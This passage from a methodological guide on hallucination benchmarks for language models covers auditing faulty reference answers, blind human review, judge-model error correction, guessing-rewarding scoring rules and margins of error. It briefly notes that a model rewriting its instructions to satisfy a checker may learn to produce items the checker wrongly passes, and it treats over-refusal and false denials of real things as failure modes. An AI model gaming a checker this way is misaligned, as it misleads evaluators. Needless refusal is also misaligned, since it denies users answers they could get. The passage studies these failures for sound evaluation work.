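| Error types with the right label | 76.0% | 94.3% |

Without checks, 24 of the 300 "false" answers were not false, and the checks reduced this to 3. Errors among the correct answers fell from 11 to 4, but chance could explain this smaller drop. If 4 in 300 is the true error rate, the 16,713 open questions in C-FAITH have about 220 wrong reference answers.

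The model also rewrote its own instructions based on the checker's feedback. The share of its items that passed every check rose from 62.5% to 88.4% after two rounds of rewriting, then fell to 86.2% after a third. Far fewer items had to be discarded as a result. The higher pass rate is weaker evidence that the items were accurate, because a model that rewrites its instructions to satisfy a checker may learn to write items that the checker wrongly passes. Here the same model wrote and checked the items, so it probably made many of the same factual errors in both roles.

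The human judges worked from the extracted passage and the same written rules, so their figures measure whether answers agreed with the passage and could not reveal errors in the encyclopedia or the rules. A builder who copies this method should use a different model as the checker and have people check a sample against outside sources.

### Using models' answers to find faulty questions

A second way to find errors is to run many models on a finished set and look for questions where the strongest ones reject the reference answer. Land and Bikel (2026) did this in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, using 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks require choosing the best response to a request, and three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. None is a hallucination set, but hallucination sets can have the same faults.

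They used an established version of the difficulty formula that adds a floor, *c*, and a ceiling, *d*:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P(match) is the chance that a model gives the reference answer. As before, θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The ceiling is P(match) for an arbitrarily strong model, which should be close to 1 for a sound question, however hard.

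For each item, Land and Bikel fitted the curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. With a ceiling of 0, stronger models become less likely to match the reference answer. The score is the difference in how well the two curves explain the models' answers:

Δℓ = average log-likelihood with d = 0 − average log-likelihood with d = 1

Suppose two weak models match the reference answer to a two-option question and two strong models do not. A rising curve might give the weak models a 50% chance of matching and the strong ones 90%. The probability of this pattern is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0025. With a falling curve that keeps the weak models at 50% but gives the strong ones 10%, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.2025. The score is (ln 0.2025 − ln 0.0025) / 4, or about 1.1. Any question with a positive score goes to review.

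Of the 19,164 items in the final fit, 874 had positive scores. GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each reference answer, and judged 81% of these 874 items to be mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% were mislabelled, leaving aside matters of opinion. These figures depend on GPT-5.4's judgment, since nobody could read all the items.

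Even at a 3% fault rate, the 18,290 unflagged items would include about 550 faulty ones, compared with about 710 among the flagged items. By these labels, the method missed over 40% of the faulty items. Builders can use it to decide which items to check first, but a short list of flagged items doesn't mean the rest of the set is free of faults.

#### Labels that are right only by the construction rule

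Land and Bikel read the flagged items and found that the most common fault was a label that correctly followed the rule used to make the item but was wrong as a judgment. In one set, a program marked a response as the best because it obeyed a formal constraint, even where another response served the user better. In another, the builders planted errors in one of two responses and labelled the other as better. They paired short versions of the sound responses with long versions of the flawed ones. The method flagged 32% of these pairs, and in some of them the longer response may well be more useful despite its planted error. The strong models may also have been wrong to prefer the longer responses, so someone has to read these items before changing a label.

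A program can also mislabel something real as "nonexistent" when it joins two halves of real names and a search finds no match. *PhantomBench* included "Ava Tropical depression" under this rule. Models' answers can reveal such a mistake. If several strong models from different companies independently answer Madagascar and January 2018, the builder should search for that storm. Agreement on the country alone would be weak evidence, because the models may be making the same guess.

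Other flagged items had inherited mistakes from older benchmarks. HaluEval could have the same problem, since its questions come from HotpotQA. A third group had no single best answer, for example because two options were equivalent.

A high score does not prove that the label is wrong. Six of 165 expert-written and expert-checked questions from GPQA Diamond also had positive scores. Weak models seemed to guess at random on these, while strong ones agreed on a tempting wrong answer. A hallucination set that includes popular misconceptions will contain many such questions, so changing every flagged label would mislabel some of the best ones.

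The method also needs many models. With all 114, 98% of the top 100 flagged items were mislabelled. With only seven, 71% were, and counting how many models disagreed with the reference answer did slightly better, at 75%. A builder with only a few models can therefore use that count instead of the formula.

#### Reading every question that a model misses

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used the simpler approach to make what they call "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Some results were:

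| | Questions examined | Removed | Reference answer corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 250 | 66 | 6 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 200 | 5 | 0 |

On most of the fifteen sets, faulty questions or labels caused more than half of the models' apparent failures. The remaining failures were real, and on most of the sets no model answered all the cleaned questions correctly, although many people had considered these benchmarks solved.

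The usual problem in the reading sets was a question so open that nobody could list every acceptable answer, so the HotpotQA figure does not mean that a third of its answers are false. This still matters for HaluEval, because ChatGPT's "false" answer to such a question may be an acceptable answer that the list omits.

Vendrow and colleagues point out that their count of flawed questions is a lower bound. If every model interprets an ambiguous question as its writer did, or has learned the same false fact, nobody checks the question. The method also depends on the models attempting an answer, so a builder should tell them to guess during this check.

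### Faults in questions written by people

People also write faulty questions, especially when they are paid per question. Workers made SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions by altering answerable ones. One worker changed "is" to "isn't" and produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" A model may decline to answer this only because it makes no sense. Lavi and colleagues derived their directions for unanswerability partly from this dataset.

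SimpleQA's question writers had to supply sources, and a second person answered each question independently, but the question set still had faults. Haas and colleagues cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to make SimpleQA Verified, and measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1, a combined accuracy score, after each step of the cutting.

| Step | Questions left | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
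| Allow only one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Fix or remove non-numeric answers with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Remove numeric answers with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
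| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that three leading models all answered | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Haas and colleagues removed 3,326 questions, most of which were not wrong. Only 145 were removed for ambiguity or conflicting sources, and many more were repetitive. For instance, 119 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so a model that had learned one list of dates could raise its score by nearly three percentage points.

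Those 145 were still 12% of the 1,218 questions that reached the source check. The rate in the original set may be lower, because Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that three models failed, and all three are especially likely to fail a question whose reference answer is wrong.

Gemini's score rose only from 55.1 to 55.6 over the whole process, but individual steps changed it more. Correcting and removing faulty reference answers raised it from 54.0 to 58.4, and making the set harder then lowered it to 55.6. Judging by the sizes and scores in the table, Gemini got only about a third of the 145 removed questions right, compared with more than half of those that stayed, so some of its apparent errors were faults in the test.

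A wrong answer on the cleaned set is more likely to be the model's own mistake, and no single topic has an outsized effect on the score. But the score is less precise because the set is smaller. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 questions, compared with 1.5 with 4,326.

One of the repairs, by Haas and colleagues, lets large numbers vary by about 5%, which suits a test of what a model knows better than a test of whether it makes things up. For a question about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, they accept anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. This avoids penalizing a model that remembers a rounded figure, but it also gives credit for a precise, made-up number that falls within the range. A builder who wants to catch made-up figures should ask for approximate numbers or keep the range narrow.

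### A protocol for checking by hand

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard careful people find this work. The researchers took 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking sets, in which a model decides whether a document supports a statement. Models narrowed these down to 344 suspicious examples, and two of the researchers examined each one. They agreed on only 52.4% at first. After a second look at the disagreements, they classed 117 of the 344 as mislabelled, 159 as ambiguous and 68 as real mistakes by the models. Once the labels were corrected and the ambiguous examples removed, MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, fell from second place to fifth among the nine compared.

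The reviewers in this study judged whether a model's reasoning was correct, so they read its argument before deciding. A persuasive argument could have swayed both of them the same way. It is safer for reviewers to reach a verdict before they see anyone else's.

The following procedure does this for a hallucination set:

1. Choose two reviewers who did not write the questions. At least one should know the subject, since an invented drug name may fool anybody but a pharmacist.
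2. Mix the real and invented items in random order. Remove the labels, the reference answers and any sign of whether a person or a model wrote each item.
3. Have each reviewer work alone and answer the question from sources. For each item, the reviewer writes down the answer or "no trace found", where they looked, the date, and any other answer that seems acceptable.
4. Require a source other than the one the question came from. Official registers, catalogues and original documents are best. Two websites that copied the same sentence count as one source, and a language model's answer does not count at all.
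5. Reveal the label and reference answer only after both reviewers have finished, and compare all three verdicts.
6. Give disagreements to a third person. Keep the original verdicts next to the final decision and the reason for it.
7. Correct the item, remove it or mark it as doubtful. Anyone who rewrites a question sends it through the procedure again.

Hiding the labels matters because a reviewer who knows that an item is supposed to be invented may stop after one failed search. A reviewer who thinks "Ava Tropical depression" could be a real storm is more likely to search for "Cyclone Ava" as well. Hiding the labels won't always work, since some invented names look invented.

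The independent source matters because a document that supports one claim may not settle others. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that when anything missing from the reference is labeled as hallucinated, most of the labeling errors are answers that are not false. A reviewer who checks only the original passage will tend to make the same mistake.

Paraphrases need a different check, in which the reviewer sees the original and the new version side by side, without the answer. The reviewer decides whether both have the same answer and whether the new version would help someone who could not answer the original. For example, "Which author of *Emma* also wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" is a bad paraphrase of "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" because mentioning *Emma* gives an extra clue.

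The record of disagreements is useful in itself because it can reveal a whole group of cases that one rule would settle. *HALT* (2026) describes an informal review that compared the reviewer's own judgments with the existing labels on a set of reasoning problems. They agreed about 90% of the time, and the disagreements involved either ambiguous prompts or responses in which the model made an error but corrected it before the end.

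Two independent verdicts also help to estimate how many faulty items both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faulty items, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first reviewer's 12, or two thirds. If the second reviewer found two thirds of all faulty items, the total is 10 / (2/3) = 15. Together they found 14, so about one remains. The number missed is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for one reviewer to see is usually hard for the other.

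### How many items to check

Two people who each check all 300 items in a set would need about 40 hours in total, at the four minutes per example that Seo and colleagues report. For a large set, reviewers have to check a random sample instead and work out what finding no errors in it shows about the whole set.

If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the chance that *n* random items are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

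(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 100 items therefore still allows an error rate of about 3%, and the limits rise if the sample contains errors:

| Errors found | Upper limit, 100 items | Upper limit, 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
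| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% |

These limits assume that reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only 80%, the limit for a clean sample of 300 rises to about 1.25%. The limits also apply only to the group sampled. If a clean sample of 300 has 100 questions about easy facts, 100 about obscure facts and 100 about invented things, the error limit is 1% for a set with those proportions, but 3% for the questions about invented things. Correcting the errors in a sample barely improves a large set, because the unread questions still contain errors.

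An error rate of up to 1% in the questions hardly matters for a model that hallucinates on 40% of the items, but it could raise the measured rate of a model with a true rate of 2% to about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.2% would take a clean sample of 1,500 questions, and at that size many builders might as well read the whole set.

Somebody should read every item in these cases:

- The set has only a few hundred items, or it is a contrastive set with a small number of pairs. Itai and colleagues computed each direction from 64 pairs, so a single bad pair contributes more than 1% of the result.
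- The sample contains an error with a cause that other items share. If one name from a list of medical terms turns out to be real, the reviewers should read every name made from that list.
- Low hallucination rates are the main result, and the builder wants to rank models that differ by a point or two.

In the last case, the builder of a large set can get much of the benefit by reading only the items that count against at least one model. If a set has 2,000 supposedly invented things and the error rates from the earlier example, the test records 138 hallucinations. Of these, 100 are correct answers about real things and 38 are actual hallucinations. Reading those 138 items, about 7% of the set, corrects the model's score.

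This review misses real things on which every model abstained. The test counts those abstentions as correct, although some may be over-refusals. Applying the same procedure to a random sample of the items that no model failed shows how common these missed real things are.

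## Scoring the answers and validating the finished set

Even when the questions are sound, the responses can be labelled incorrectly. A set with thousands of questions needs a judge model to label the responses, and the judge needs rules for those that a person would also find hard to label.

### Four labels

Each label describes what the response does. What it means for the score depends on the question.

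| Label | What the response does | If the thing asked about is real | If it is invented, or the premise is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the reference answer | Success | Impossible |
| Wrong | States something false or baseless as fact | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Abstained | Admits ignorance or declines | Over-refusal, if the model could have answered | Acceptable |
| Premise corrected | Says that the thing does not exist or that an assumption is false | A false denial | The best response |

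Many judges merge the last two labels into "abstained", which hides false denials of real but obscure things.

Some responses fit more than one label. For example, a response to a question about an invented bone disease may state that the name is unfamiliar but suggests a disorder of nerves and bones. Jung and Gonen count this kind of hedged guess as abstention. That is reasonable if the hedge covers every claim, but if the response then lists the usual drugs for the disease without hedging, the label should be "wrong". If a hedged guess about a real fact matches the reference answer, the judge can mark it correct and record the hedge separately.

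A model can also correct one error and add another. When Ardoin and colleagues asked Llama 3 about *The Song of Seraphim* by the invented composer Ansel Roemer, it replied that Charles Gounod, not Roemer, had composed the piece in 1868 to a poem by Cardinal Newman. The reply dropped the invented composer but gave the invented work a real composer, a date and a poet. This answer should be labelled "wrong", because a false statement presented as fact is a hallucination whatever comes before it.

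This rule can change a result considerably. Of the abstentions that Jung and Gonen checked by hand, 17% contained false details. If that share held for a model that abstains on 90% of questions, about 15% of all its responses would be abstentions containing false details, more than the 10% that the judge recorded as hallucinations.

Sometimes the model answers about a similar real thing instead of the invented one. Ardoin and colleagues asked for synonyms of two invented French words, "petiton" and "périton". For the first, Llama wrote "Pétition: supplique", showing that it had switched to the real word for a petition. For the second, it wrote only "Abdomen". It may have read the word as *péritoine*, the lining of the abdomen, but the user can't tell. A substitution can count as a correction if the answer makes it clear; otherwise the answer is wrong.

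Jung and Gonen's most debatable category covers replies such as "X is not something that was released at a certain point". The model declines to give a date but treats X as real. They count this as abstention, although a user would conclude that X exists.

A builder can handle such cases by asking the judge several narrow questions instead of one broad one. The questions can be whether the response treats the thing as real, whether it states anything specific about the thing without a hedge, and whether it makes claims about anything else that would need checking. A short program can then turn the judge's answers into a label, and anyone can apply a different rule to the same answers without running the judge again.

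### How two studies checked their judges

Ardoin and colleagues used Llama 3 to judge Llama 3's responses. Their prompt told the judge to act as a professor grading students' texts about a subject. A text got 1 if it contained some information on the subject, and 0 if it contained none or stated that the subject didn't exist. The judge's scores matched human labels 95% of the time.

That is adequate for tracking a large change in confabulation as they steered the model. But the prompt doesn't tell the grader to check whether the information is true. This doesn't matter for an invented word, since any definition is made up, but a false biography of a real person would get the same grade as an accurate one.

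An accuracy of 95% can also hide a poor judge. If 90% of the sample consists of confabulations, a judge that catches all of them and mislabels half of the other responses is still 95% accurate. A builder therefore needs two figures:

- Sensitivity: the share of real hallucinations that the judge flags.
- Specificity: the share of all other responses that it correctly leaves unflagged.

Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge and compared it with people on 120 responses. Four graduate students, one of them an author, decided whether each response was an abstention. The researchers then applied the alternative annotator test, which asks whether a model could replace one of the annotators:

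1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each response, compare how well the judge and the absent annotator agree with the other three.
3. Count a win for the judge if a statistical test shows that it does not trail the absent annotator by more than a chosen margin, here 0.15.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the judge wins.

Gemini's winning rate was 1.00, so it won against all four annotators. On an average of 98% of the responses, it agreed with the remaining annotators at least as well as the excluded annotator did. This is good evidence that the judge labels abstention about as well as a graduate student in the same laboratory. A winning rate of 1.00 does not mean that the judge is 100% accurate, because ties count in its favour and the margin allows it to be somewhat worse than the annotators. The test also doesn't measure sensitivity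 or specificity, so nobody can use it to correct a hallucination rate.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

The rate that a judge reports is a mixture of real hallucinations that it caught and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

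If the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, an observed hallucination rate of 10% is corrected to (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.90, or about 5.6%. Nearly half of the flagged responses are false alarms, because responses without hallucinations far outnumber those with them.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity is 97% instead of 95%, the corrected rate is 7.6%, and if it is 93%, the corrected rate is 3.4%. To measure a specificity of 95% to within 2 points, people have to label about 460 responses that are not hallucinations, which is far more than most studies check.

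The judge's error rates must also be measured on the same kind of response they are used to correct, because a figure from one kind of question can be badly wrong for another. In *PhantomBench*, Llama 3.1 8B had a hallucination rate of 1.4% on questions about dates. Correcting that rate with a specificity of 95% would give −4%, which is impossible. Even if every flagged response was a false alarm, the judge wrongly flagged no more than 1.4% of responses, so its specificity on those questions must have been at least about 98.6%.

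When hallucinations are rare, it is often easier to have people read every flagged response and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and the readers confirm 53. They also read 300 of the 900 unflagged responses and find one missed hallucination, which suggests about three in all 900. The estimated total is 56 in 1,000, or 5.6%, and it requires no assumption about the judge.

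### How the scoring rule affects guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations persist partly because of how researchers score tests.

The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it hasn't learned. Under the paper's assumptions, a model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least as high as the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong.

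Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, and compare versions on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average (0.01 points) than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, could still grade a hallucinated answer higher than "I don't know".

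In its announcement of the paper, OpenAI illustrates this with two of its own models on SimpleQA. The last three rows of the table below can be calculated from the first three.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Correct minus wrong | −4 | −51 |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

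By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a confidence target *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the average score for answering is:

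expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the target, *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for the 0.75 target, but its formula gives 3.) At a target of 0.75, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. The paper recommends that established benchmarks adopt this rule, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the many benchmarks that favour guessing.

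The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from scoring. The paper offers proofs and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment showing that hallucination falls when developers change the scoring. The two OpenAI models were ranked on the same leaderboards, yet one abstained on half the questions and the other almost never did, so accuracy scores evidently do not prevent a developer from training a model to abstain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about scoring but names other causes of overconfidence, including training on human ratings that favour confident responses.

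Telling a model that mistakes lose 9 points may also make it behave quite differently than it does when an ordinary user asks the same question. In the SyntHal tests, adding one sentence inviting "I don't know" brought most hallucination rates to nearly zero. A stated target measures whether a model can judge its own confidence when warned, so the tester has to leave the warning out to measure how often the model makes things up in ordinary use.

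Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their three categories treat a date that is wrong by one day the same as one that is wrong by a century, and don't cover a model that leaves out a doubtful detail or asks what the user meant. They admit that the right penalty for an error depends on the harm it would do, which varies with the user. A builder who has to publish a single score can choose a penalty based on that harm, but should print the share of answers with each label next to the score so that readers can apply their own penalty.

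### AA-Omniscience

One widely reported benchmark already subtracts points for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The authors work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Their main score, the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100:

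index = percentage correct − percentage wrong

Abstentions count as zero, so the arithmetic of this score, though not necessarily anything else about it, matches the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a target of 0.5. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have been a good result soon after the benchmark appeared. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13.

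The benchmark also has a hallucination rate with an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it can rise even when the model makes no more errors. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, gets 300 wrong and abstains on 300. Its rate is 300 / 600, or 50%. If a new version correctly answers 200 of the questions on which the old one abstained, and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 300 / 400, or 75%. Its index, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, improves from 10 to 30.

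The current version is 1.1, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions and each model answers them once. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists these leaders:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
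| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The news report *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a rate close to the one Artificial Analysis lists for Argon.

Fable 5.1 also has the highest accuracy, 68%. Since its index is 46, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate 22 / 32, or about 69%. The same arithmetic for Carbon gives an accuracy of about 59%, with wrong answers to about 5% of all questions. When Fable doesn't give a correct answer, it usually gives a wrong one, while Carbon usually declines to answer.

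Neither the hallucination rate nor accuracy is enough on its own. In an earlier copy of the results, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall Intelligence Index, and gives accuracy twice the weight.

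### Validating the set

The builder first pilots the questions on at least three models of clearly different strength, using perhaps 50 questions of each kind, and reads every response. Stronger models should answer more of the obscure questions correctly. If they don't, the reference answers or the prompts need checking. Questions about invented things don't necessarily follow this pattern. When Jung and Gonen asked what invented terms meant, Llama 3 70B hallucinated on 51% and the 8B version on 26%. Within the Qwen3 family, the rate fell from 23% for the smallest model to 8% at 14 billion parameters, then rose to 14% at 32 billion.

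A pilot also reveals responses that stop too early. At its medium reasoning level, gpt-oss-20b finished only 25% of its answers to questions about where an invented term came from, so the published hallucination rate of 44% covers only a quarter of those questions. At the high level it finished so few that Jung and Gonen left out the results. A builder who notices this can raise the token limit before the main run.

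The builder should check the easy controls next. Every model should answer nearly all of them correctly in fresh responses. If a model gets only 90% right, the builder should sort its failures into wrong answers, abstentions and judge errors before looking at any other result.

The builder can then break the results down by kind of question and check whether one group accounts for most of the errors. A 12% hallucination rate on invented things might combine 3% on people, places and films with 39% on medicines. The high rate on medicines could reflect a real weakness in the model, or the list of invented medicines could contain real ones.

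The builder then repeats the test, both with the same wording and with other wordings. Repeating the same wording shows how much the results vary by chance when the model samples its answers. Changing the wording can change how models rank as well as their hallucination rates. Among the six main models in *PhantomBench*, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest hallucination rate on questions about dates but the fourth lowest when asked whether the thing existed. If the ranking changes with the wording, the builder should publish the results for each wording and avoid naming a single best model.

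#### Confidence intervals

Every rate needs a margin of error. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent questions, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 10% on 200 questions, this gives √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.021. The margin is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. For rates near zero, the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is more accurate because it never goes below zero. In this example, it runs from 6.6% to 14.9%.

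Correcting for judge error widens the margin of error. In the example above, the correction divides by 0.9, so the corrected rate of 5.6% has a margin of about 4.6 points, even if the builder knows the judge's error rates exactly.

Answers to questions about the same thing are not independent. If a builder asks five questions about each of 200 invented names, and a model that accepts a name as real answers all five, the 1,000 responses contain little more information than 200 would. The builder should then calculate the margin of error by name rather than by response, for example by repeatedly drawing 200 names at random with replacement and recomputing the rate each time.

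Two models that answered the same questions should be compared on the questions where only one of them hallucinated. Suppose model A hallucinates on 20 of 200 questions and model B on 30, so their separate intervals overlap. If both hallucinate on 18 of the same questions, A fails alone on 2 and B fails alone on 12. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. If they share only 8, the split is 12 to 22, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time. Published totals rarely allow this calculation. Fable 5.1's index of 46 has a margin of about 3 points, so without the answers to each question nobody can tell whether its 2-point gap to Opus 5.5 is real.

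#### Agreement with an independent set

The last step is to run the same models on a set that other people built by another method, and compare the rankings. Artificial Analysis compared the public and private questions in version 1.1 across 86 models and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. This is good evidence that models have not gained much from seeing the public questions, but the company built both sets, so they would share any flaw in how it writes or scores questions.

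A correlation based on only a few models is imprecise. With six models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.98. If two sets give conflicting results, the builder should compare their prompts, kinds of question and judges one at a time, for instance by running one set's judge on the other set's responses.

### Ageing and renewal

A valid question set gradually stops being valid as models train on text about its questions. Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder was unknown to every model until Ardoin and colleagues published a paper that calls it "not a real condition". A model that trains on that paper can learn that the disorder is fictional, and its correct answer will then no longer show how it handles an unfamiliar name. A model could also learn that the disorder is real, because the paper prints Llama's made-up list of symptoms.

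Reference answers go out of date when companies replace their chief executives or researchers correct old dates, so each answer needs a date and some need an expiry date. Easy questions also stop distinguishing between models as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models now master within months some evaluations meant to stay difficult for years.

Artificial Analysis removed such questions from version 1.1, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Suppose a model gives 50 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 abstentions. If the builder drops 20 questions that the model answered correctly, the model's index falls from 30 to 12.5. Its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis' definition stays at 40%, because the denominator excludes correct answers. Scores from different versions are comparable only if the builder runs some of the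 same models on both.

Builders can slow the ageing by keeping questions private or avoid some of it by making new ones:

| | Private questions | Regenerated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison over time | Direct, since the questions stay the same | Needs the same models on the old and new questions |
| Exposure | The company that runs a model receives every question sent to it | Each version is new when testing starts |
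| Checking by outsiders | Impossible without access | Possible, since the builder can publish used questions |
| New work each time | Update facts that have changed | Check that every new name is still free |
| Best suited to | Obscure facts, which take long to collect | Invented names, which a program can produce |

*PhantomBench* and *HalluLens* both allow for new names. A hallucination set can combine private factual questions with invented names that are replaced for each round. Publishing a small sample of each kind of question also lets outsiders inspect the quality.

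To check that a new round is as difficult as the last, the builder can keep two or three open-weight models as a fixed reference. If one of them hallucinated on 12% of the old names and 18% of the new ones, and the margin of error is small enough to rule out chance, the new names are harder to reject. Models available only through a company's servers make poor references because the company can change or withdraw them.

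### What the documentation should state

Someone who reads a hallucination rate should be able to work out what it is a share of, what could have distorted it and how to measure it again. The documentation therefore needs the following:

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The claim that the set can support, and the uses for which it is unsuitable |
| Questions | The number of each kind, how people or models wrote them, and the models used to select or reject them |
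| Invented things | How the builder made the names, where and when somebody searched for them, and how many turned out to be real |
| Reference answers | The source and date of each, and the error rate that reviewers found |
| Test conditions | The exact model version, date, prompt, system prompt, sampling settings, token limit and access to search |
| Labels | The definition of each label and the rule for hedged guesses, partial denials and substitutions |
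| Judge | The model and prompt, the number of responses that people labelled, and the sensitivity and specificity for each kind of question |
| Results | The share of every label for each kind of question, the denominator, the margin of error and the number of unfinished responses |
| Surface differences | The score of a classifier that uses only wording and length, which matters most for a contrastive set |
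| Versions | A list of changes, which questions are private, and the date of the next check |

If the questions are public, the responses should be too, so that readers who disagree with a label can recalculate the result. For a single result, most of this information fits into a few sentences. An entry for an imaginary model might read: "Without search or an invitation to say 'I don't know', Model X invented details in response to 20 of 200 questions about nonexistent medicines (10%, 95% interval 6.6% to 14.9%). It abstained on 130 and said on the other 50 that the medicine did not exist. It answered 99 of 100 easy questions about real medicines correctly. Two pharmacists searched for every name in September 2026. The judge's sensitivity and specificity on these questions were both 95%, so the corrected rate is about 5.6%."
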